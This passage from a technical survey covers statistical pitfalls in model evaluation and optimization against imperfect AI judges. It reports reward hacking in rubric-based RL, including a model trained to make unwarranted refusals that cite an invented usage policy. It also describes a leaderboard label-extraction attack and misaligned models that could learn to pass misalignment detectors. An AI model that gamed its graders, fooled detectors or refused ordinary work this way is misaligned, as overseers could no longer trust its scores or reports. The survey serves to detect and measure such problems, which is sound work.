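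Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on the selection reduces statistical power. When the top candidates have similar scores, choosing the winner uses most of the information in its score and leaves little for estimating how good it is. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that confidence intervals conditioned on the selection can have infinite average width.

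Conditioning also requires a precise description of the selection rule. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, provided one for the lasso, a popular method that selects variables by shrinking many coefficients to exactly zero. They showed that the datasets for which the lasso chooses the same variables with the same signs form a region defined by linear inequalities. Within that region, a coefficient's estimate follows a normal distribution with its ends cut off, and the confidence interval is calculated from that distribution. Their main result assumes normal errors with known variance. Other selection rules need their own derivations, and if a developer chose a checkpoint after looking through graphs and sample outputs, nobody can write down the rule.

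Adding random noise to the scores before picking a winner can narrow the intervals, because the noisy choice uses up less of the information in the scores. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) gives a formula for how narrow the intervals can be at a given noise level, aiming for unconditional coverage. The formula is less helpful with few candidates. For twenty checkpoints and a moderate setting, the interval's half-width shrinks from 3.0 to 2.6 standard errors, but the added noise averages more than six standard errors, so a choice among similar checkpoints would be close to random.

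### Sample splitting and data thinning

*Sample splitting*, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommended for brain scans, is much simpler. A team that picks a checkpoint with one set of prompts and measures it with another can use the ordinary confidence interval formula and get valid conditional coverage, even if it picked the checkpoint by instinct. If a benchmark contains forty rewordings of the same request, all forty belong in the same set.

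Splitting the data leaves less for each step. Using 500 prompts for choosing and 500 for measuring, instead of all 1,000 for both, raises the standard error of the final figure from 0.95 to 1.34 points. Fithian and colleagues showed that splitting also wastes information, because the choice usually doesn't use all the information in the first half. Their alternative, *data carving*, recovers the remainder, but it again needs a special derivation for each selection rule.

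The remedies give quite different 95% intervals for the same example. In this example, every true rate is 10%, the winner scores 8.2% and the runner-up scores 8.6%. The last two rows assume that the new measurement equals its expected value of 10%.

| Method | 95% interval for the winner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, ignoring the selection | 6.3% to 10.1% |
| Simultaneous intervals (Bonferroni) | 5.3% to 11.1% |
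| Conditioning on the win | 6.5% to 16.6% |
| Choosing on 500 prompts, measuring on the other 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Choosing on 1,000 prompts, measuring on 1,000 new ones | 8.1% to 11.9% |

The ordinary interval happens to include 10% here, but barely. Of the valid rows, the last is best for most teams, because new prompts are easier to get than new brain scans or patients, and only the winner needs to be tested on them.

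Splitting is impossible when there is only one number per candidate. *Data thinning* gets around this by dividing the number itself. If Y is normally distributed with mean μ and known variance σ², the analyst chooses a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draws random noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and forms two pieces:

Y_select = εY + ζ

Y_measure = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two pieces add up to Y. Their covariance is zero because the shared Y contributes ε(1 − ε)σ² and the shared noise contributes −ε(1 − ε)σ². For normal variables, zero covariance means the pieces are independent, so the analyst can pick a winner with the first piece and measure it with the second. A larger ε uses more of the information for the choice.

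A version of thinning works for counts out of a known total, such as 82 unsafe answers in 1,000, though no version works for a single yes-or-no answer. Thinning a count is equivalent to splitting the prompts at random, but it doesn't require access to the individual answers.

Thinning relies on the data following the assumed distribution. Neufeld and colleagues tried it on real gene measurements from 1,000 blood cells of the same type. They sorted the cells into two clusters and tested which genes differed between them, expecting to find no true differences. Thinning made false findings less likely than using all the data twice, but the p-values were still somewhat too small, probably because the measurements did not follow the assumed distribution. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) later relaxed this requirement for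 the lasso and related methods by thinning a quantity that becomes approximately normal in large samples, whatever the distribution of the original data. The observations still have to be independent.

### When each test depends on the last

All these remedies are easiest to apply when a team makes one choice from a fixed list. In practice, a team often tests a checkpoint, changes the training based on the score, and tests the next checkpoint on the same prompts. Statisticians call this reuse of prompts *adaptive*. The team can't list the candidates in advance, because later ones depend on earlier scores.

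Adaptive reuse can do far more damage than picking a winner. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose correct labels are hidden, and the leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than 50%, and builds a final submission from their majority vote on each item. Each list kept reveals a little about the hidden labels, and the vote combines this information.

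With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the highest-scoring submission will get about 52.6% by chance. The majority vote will score about 61%, although its accuracy on new items is 50%. With k submissions and n labels, the error from picking the best of k fixed submissions grows roughly as √(log k / n), but under the majority-vote attack it grows as √(k / n).

Reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy even when no one cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The data had 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout set, and looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set.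 As a precaution, she kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set. She then built a classifier from the 500 strongest, and it scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

The analyst had already used the holdout set to check the attributes. Kriegeskorte and colleagues deliberately made the same mistake when they used all the scanning runs to choose voxels.

### The reusable holdout

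Dwork and colleagues proposed that analysts never see the holdout set directly and instead send questions to an algorithm, which they named Thresholdout. A question might be how often a certain classifier is right. Thresholdout handles it as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
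3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The design comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no answer depends much on any single holdout example, the analyst cannot learn the quirks of the sample, whatever she does with the answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting and gave a valid estimate of its accuracy.

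Confirming a training result reveals so little about the holdout set that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the set's size. The number of times the analyst's training results turn out to be wrong can grow only with the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes in proposing an alternative. The mathematical guarantee is so cautious that, taken literally, it would require about 55 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten wrong training results. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires. A team that uses Thresholdout at practical sizes is therefore relying more on experiments than on the theorem.

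### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt addressed the narrower problem of keeping an accurate record of the best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

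With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden labels. In the worst case, with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error grows as the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. A second version replaces the preset margin with a statistical comparison of the new submission and the previous best.

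The researchers replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a competition on the website Kaggle to predict the quality of photos. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, and the few changes in the top ten were within sampling noise. Because the competition had shown little overfitting, the test showed that the Ladder does no harm but could not show much benefit.

The Ladder has a loophole, since a participant with several accounts gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer could have the same problem if several of its teams query the same safety test and share what they learn.

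The Ladder also does not remove the ordinary winner's curse. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can push the worst-case error below a level proportional to √(log k / n), even when all submissions are fixed in advance. If the twenty checkpoints went through the Ladder one by one, the reported figure would usually still be below 10%.

### The ImageNet retests

By the late 2010s, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. If adaptive reuse of their test sets were as harmful in practice as in the worst case, much of the reported progress would not have been real.

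Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether image classifiers generalize to new data by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and following the original instructions for selecting and labeling images. Across a wide range of old and new models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

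At first sight this looks like severe overfitting. The researchers divided the drop into three possible parts:

- an *adaptivity gap*, because people had tuned the models to the old test images
- a *distribution gap*, because the new images were different in kind, for example harder
- a *generalization gap*, from the luck of which new images they drew

Luck could account for only about 1 point. To separate the other two, they compared models from different years. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. They generally lost less:

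| Benchmark and model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. As evidence, they showed that including only the easiest images they had collected recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. An earlier retest, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had also found no sign that tuning on the test set led to overfitting.

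The argument is indirect because nobody had kept back a second random sample from the original collection, which could have been used to measure the adaptivity gap. A gap that was the same for all the models would also have gone undetected, though it's hard to see why the earliest models would have had one.

Large test sets probably helped keep the damage small. ImageNet scores came from 50,000 images, so the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy was about 0.18 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would have gained only about 0.6 points by luck. So did the size of the improvements, which were often much larger than the noise, as in the simulations where one candidate was far ahead.

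How researchers used the scores may also have helped. Blum and Hardt suggested that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. They also noticed that the leading submissions in the Kaggle competition tended to fail on the same items. When models make the same mistakes, chance produces smaller differences between their scores.

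Many safety tests lack these advantages. They may have only a few hundred prompts, the harms they count are rare, and late checkpoints from one training run can be nearly equal in quality. Even with a perfect judge, if twenty checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 2% and the team tests each on its own 500 prompts, the one that scores best will have only four or five unsafe answers on average. The team would report a rate of about 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

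## A mathematical model of optimizing against an imperfect judge

The statistical remedies correct for luck but not for the judge's mistakes. When the judge is wrong, a short calculation shows how much of a measured improvement is real and how much of the inflation a second judge would reveal.

### Quality, error and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a language model grades each response against written criteria. They described the judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The same split works for a policy's average score on a test:

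S = Q + E + N

Q is the policy's true average quality, E is the judge's average error on that policy's outputs, and N is sampling noise, which is zero on average. Testing the same policy on new prompts of the same kind changes only N.

A judge that makes the same error on every output gives wrong scores but still ranks the outputs correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a judge that adds a constant to the true reward. Picking the output it scores highest cannot lower true quality on average. Optimization exploits differences in error, as when a judge overrates some outputs more than others.

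Wang and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only for cases where the average bias rises while true quality stagnates or falls. Inflation is broader and includes any rise in E.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose a judge scores many candidates, which could be responses or whole policies. Leaving out noise for now, each candidate's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the judge's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances v and b, so S has variance v + b.

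The best estimate of a candidate's quality from its score is the score times the regression slope:

Cov(Q, S) / Var(S) = v / (v + b)

For normal variables, the part of Q that this estimate misses is independent of S. A procedure that looks only at the scores therefore cannot change the average of that part. If it raises the average score by D, the result is:

True gain = D × v / (v + b)

Inflation = D × b / (v + b)

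The formula is the same whether the procedure picks the single best candidate, keeps all those above a threshold or makes high-scoring candidates more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an equivalent result, describing optimization effort as divided between real quality and error in proportion to their variances.

Noise adds a third component to the gain in score. Let v = b = 1, let the noise have variance 0.5, and suppose selection raises the score by 2.5. The total variance is 2.5, so the true gain is 2.5 × 1/2.5 = 1. If the team retests the selected candidates with the same judge on new prompts, it will on average measure a gain of 2.5 × 2/2.5 = 2. Retesting removes the 0.5 that came from noise (the winner's curse), but the measured gain is still twice the true gain.

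### What a second judge adds

A second judge gives the score Q + E₂. Assume that its error has the same variance b as the first judge's, is also independent of quality, and has a correlation r with the first judge's error. The covariance of the two scores is then v + rb. When selection raises the training judge's score by D, the second judge's average rises by:

D × (v + rb) / (v + b)

Subtracting the true gain leaves D × rb / (v + b), which is r times the training judge's inflation. For v = b = 1 and D = 2, the figures are:

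| Correlation between the judges' errors (r) | Gain by the training judge | Gain by the second judge | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, the second judge removes half of the inflation. At r = 0.9, half of the improvement is still false, but the two judges nearly agree, so a reader could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

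The second judge's accuracy matters too. If its error has variance b₂, its scores keep a fraction r × √(b₂/b) of the inflation. A second judge with r = 0.5 and four times the first judge's error variance would show the full gain of 2, so it would reveal none of the inflation.

A team usually knows only the gains in the two judges' scores. Gains of 2 and 1.5 fit v = b = 1 with r = 0.5, which makes the true gain 1. They also fit a true gain of 1.5 if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, or a true gain of 0 if the errors correlate at 0.75. To tell these cases apart, the team needs information about r, for example from human labels for outputs that both judges have scored.

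Comparing the two judges provides a check that needs no human labels. In this model, the second judge's gain divided by the first's (here 0.75) equals the correlation between their scores before selection. If that correlation was 0.75 but the second judge's gain is only a third of the first's, the optimization has found errors that were rare or absent among the original outputs.

Different judges' errors can also coincide almost completely. Liu and colleagues trained a model that learned to refuse requests by citing an invented usage policy and then to declare its refusal appropriate. The training judge rewarded this, and so did gpt-oss-120b, the larger model whose labels were used to train that judge. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, made the same error.

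### Optimization pressure

The size of D depends on how hard the developer optimizes. A common measure of this pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy favors outputs that used to be rare.

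*Best-of-n sampling*, in which the system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, has a simple formula:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n responses are almost certain to differ from one another, which is usually true of long texts.

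Combining best-of-n sampling with the Gaussian case shows how the figures grow. The table again uses v = b = 1 and r = 0.5:

| Responses per prompt (n) | Bound on KL | Gain by the training judge | Gain by the second judge | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Eight responses are enough to produce the example with gains of 2, 1.5 and 1, but the returns then diminish. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no algorithm can avoid this if very high scores are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with variance σ². The gain in the judge's score is then at most √(2σ² × KL).

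Mroueh also considered a judge whose error is at most ε on every output. Optimization can then produce inflation of at most 2ε. This guarantee is useful only if the judge's error is small on every possible output. For a classifier that labels each response safe or unsafe, missing even one type of harm makes ε as large as it can be.

### The curves of 2022

In the Gaussian case, inflation grows with the pressure, but true quality also keeps rising. Experiments with language models gave a less comfortable result.

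Gao and colleagues needed far more quality ratings than people could supply, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality and called them "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's preferences. Each small model then served as the training judge for a policy, which they optimized by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

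With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the change in the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rise in the gold score, and β sets the later decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the policy is no better than it was at the start. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

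Larger training judges had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Judges trained on more data also did better. The policy's size made little difference to how much it exploited the judge. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on divergence stopped training earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used much more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. A developer therefore cannot apply a divergence limit found with one method to the other. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the training judge's score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

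Gao and colleagues linked α to the loss that the Gaussian case describes. They attributed most of β to outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the judge might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiment used older models, and the gold judge was a reward model from the same family as the training judges, so human ratings might have followed different curves.

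Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and the training judge learns from M comparisons between pairs. The true gain is at most:

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit on true quality, so once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, extra optimization cannot raise that limit.

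The researchers tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score closely followed √(log M), although for the smallest judge log M fit about as well. Progress is therefore slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The researchers used the gold scores to find each peak, and a developer who has only the training judge cannot tell where the peak is.

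### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Tails matter because optimization selects for extreme scores. If the judge's error has a heavier tail than true quality, an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a procedure that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

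When the judge's error is heavy-tailed, limiting the policy's divergence from the starting policy does not prevent the score from rising without any improvement in true quality. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting policy, so errors above 100 occur in one answer in a million. If training raises that rate to 1%, the average score rises by about 1.5, at a divergence of about 0.08. If the trained policy instead produces errors above 10,000 in 0.01% of its answers, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence is below 0.002. True quality is unchanged in both cases. With normally distributed error, producing errors of 100 standard deviations in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 50.

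Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would receive extreme scores, but the text they found was too improbable, and gained too little reward, for a policy to benefit from it. They could not search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

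A classifier that returns a probability cannot have heavy tails in this sense, because its score stays between 0 and 1, but the classifier can still have a blind spot.

### Error that depends on quality

If the errors of reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is probably that error and quality are not independent. They give an example in which true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge is right on average at every level of quality. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs whose quality is within 1 of the average. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling output that the judge has overrated, so true quality levels off as selection becomes stricter.

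If quality and error have covariance c, the Gaussian formula changes to:

True gain = D × (v + c) / (v + b + 2c)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this result for cases where quality varies more than error, so the true gain is always positive. When error varies more and the judge overrates the poorest outputs most, the same regression shows that true quality can fall as the score rises. For example, if quality has variance v = 1, error has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5, a rise of 2 in the score means a loss of 0.5 in true quality.

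The two researchers also constructed a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. Optimization then drives quality toward its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the "strong" form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is harmful, as opposed to the "weak" form, in which it is useless.

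Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to a judge. They used a language model's score as the reference for quality and added a bonus of 0.5 to responses with a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for the response itself. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score in eight settings (four biases on each of two datasets), and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

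The policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. On each dataset, it did so earlier when the feature had tended to appear in successful responses at the start of training, probably because rewards for good work also reinforced the feature. In the other two settings, the policy never exploited the bonus, and the researchers suspect it produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. The average error E therefore depends on both the judge and what the policy learns to produce.

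*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four ways true quality can change during optimization against an imperfect judge. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### Selecting finished models with a detector

Optimization can create outputs that fool a judge, so a developer might keep the judge out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. Matt MacDermott argued for this in a forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025).

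In his example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, but only 10% of them work. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. If the developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, which takes five or six attempts on average, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

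If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. He assumes that a small change can make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned, and that training would find this change. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is, as he acknowledges, a judgment about how training behaves.

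Another reason to expect best-of-n sampling to differ from training is that choosing one of n candidates can make any type of candidate at most n times as likely. If one model in a million would fool the detector by some trick, picking the best of ten raises the chance of getting such a model to at most one in 100,000. Training has no such limit, since it can make a rare behavior common through thousands of small steps. The limit no longer protects against the trick if the candidates are checkpoints from a run that used the same detector as a reward, because the trick may already be common among them.

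Real development is also less clear-cut than the example, because developers choose their next idea based on earlier results, which gradually turns the detector into a training signal. MacDermott accepts this but points out that machine-learning researchers have long chosen models by their validation scores, and that this causes much less overfitting than training on those scores would.

Another objection is that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance that a passing model is aligned to only about 2%. Commenters added that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is hard, nearly all of them may fail, and a model that finally passes after many failures deserves more suspicion than the formula implies.

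A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

Odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training against a detector can change both factors. It may ruin the detector, so that every model passes and the ratio falls to 1. But if it also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the result is better than the 50% from selection. The reply argues that this could happen if early training shapes a model's values before the model can fake the test. It also notes that a developer who can afford only one or two large training runs cannot keep discarding models.

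In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, discarding the flagged responses gave a harm rate between those of the two training outcomes, so either side can be right. By this arithmetic, selection is better only when training teaches the policy more about evading the judge than about behaving well.

Using several detectors could considerably improve the odds that a model that passes is aligned. If a model in MacDermott's example has to pass two equally good detectors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that it is aligned rises from 50% to 90%. If both detectors always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 50%.

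Selection also prevents a developer from using the detector to measure the accepted models' safety. Every accepted model has passed, so the pass rate is 100%, although only half of these models are aligned. A developer who selects with a detector therefore needs a different measurement for the safety report, even if the detector never influenced training.

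## Experiments that compare the training judge with a held-out judge

A second judge is usually the cheapest alternative to measuring safety with the training judge. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with not using one. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about scientific documents, using gpt-oss-20b as the judge. On questions kept out of training, the average score from the same judge rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the researchers had also used that judge's scores to choose the checkpoint. They acknowledge that the result does not rule out "judge-specific reward hacking". The model also improved by about 5 points on average on four benchmarks with answer keys, so it did learn something, but nobody can tell how much of the 45.6-point rise reflects real improvement.

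### Two judges, the same outputs

In a typical two-judge experiment, one judge supplies the reward throughout training. At regular intervals, the policy answers a fixed set of test prompts, and both the training judge and a held-out judge grade the answers. The two scores usually rise together at first. It is a warning sign if the training judge's score then keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with reward models in 2022. Most experiments from 2026 instead use prompted language models as judges, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge checks for each response.

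The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may simply be stricter. If the held-out judge always scores 30 points lower than the training judge, the gap is 30 points both before and after training, however much the policy improves. The gap can also grow without reward hacking. If the held-out judge gives half as much credit for everything, a real improvement might move the two scores from 40 and 20 to 80 and 40, which doubles the gap. Neither kind of strictness can make one score fall while the other rises. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore treats this divergence as evidence of reward hacking and does not interpret the size of the gap.

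They acknowledge an exception, which is that the held-out judge's errors may change as the policy changes. If training makes answers longer and the held-out judge unfairly marks down long answers, the scores it gives can fall while quality stays the same. So a divergence between the two judges' scores is a reason to look at the outputs.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The held-out judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token and would have been too expensive to use at every training step. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the models' answers to test prompts that were separate from the training prompts. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The science test used 368 prompts from ResearchQA,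 a benchmark of scholarly questions.

For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The held-out score fell more steeply on science prompts, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. A team that watched only the training judge's score would have kept training for hundreds of steps while the model got worse.

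Bias in the held-out judge is unlikely to explain the disagreement, given what the model wrote. At step 600, 43.4% of all science criteria were judged met by the training judge but unmet by the held-out judge, and the reverse happened for 0.1%. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Such answers can satisfy a generic criterion like "well organized" on any prompt, regardless of their content.

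To avoid rewarding the same criteria every time, the researchers remove a new random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They grade all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

A small calculation shows why randomly dropping criteria might discourage shortcuts. In a group of ten responses scored on equally weighted criteria, response A is one of only two that meet a certain criterion. This puts it 0.8 above the group average on that criterion, and it is average on the rest. Response B meets eight criteria that nine of the ten responses meet, which puts it 0.1 above average on each. Both have a total lead of 0.8. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average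 0.4, but A's lead is either 0.8 or zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while B's has a standard deviation of 0.14. A response that does well on many criteria therefore gets a steadier reward than one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

The table shows the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the held-out judge rejected.

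| Prompts and share of criteria dropped | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, about half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria made little difference to the best score. It mainly slowed the decline that followed, and on science prompts the held-out score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

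Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. The only repeated setting was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with about half the criteria dropped, and its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The two repeats differ by more than the medical gain in the table, so that gain could be due to chance. The 7-point gain on science prompts is less likely to be due to chance.

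The same problem affects a refinement called block dropout, which removes similar criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the policy can usually still earn the reward. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that this improved the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain comes from the repeated setting, and the earlier pair of runs in that setting shows a loss of 1.1 points.

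### A better judge with the same rubric

A more accurate training judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The held-out judge was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers the model wrote before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1%.

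The researchers looked at what the policy had just learned rather than at total scores. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false by the panel's standard. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The two judges had differed by about nine points in accuracy on the original model's answers, and the difference between them became much larger during training.

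The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers while it was shown the rubric, then calculated how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

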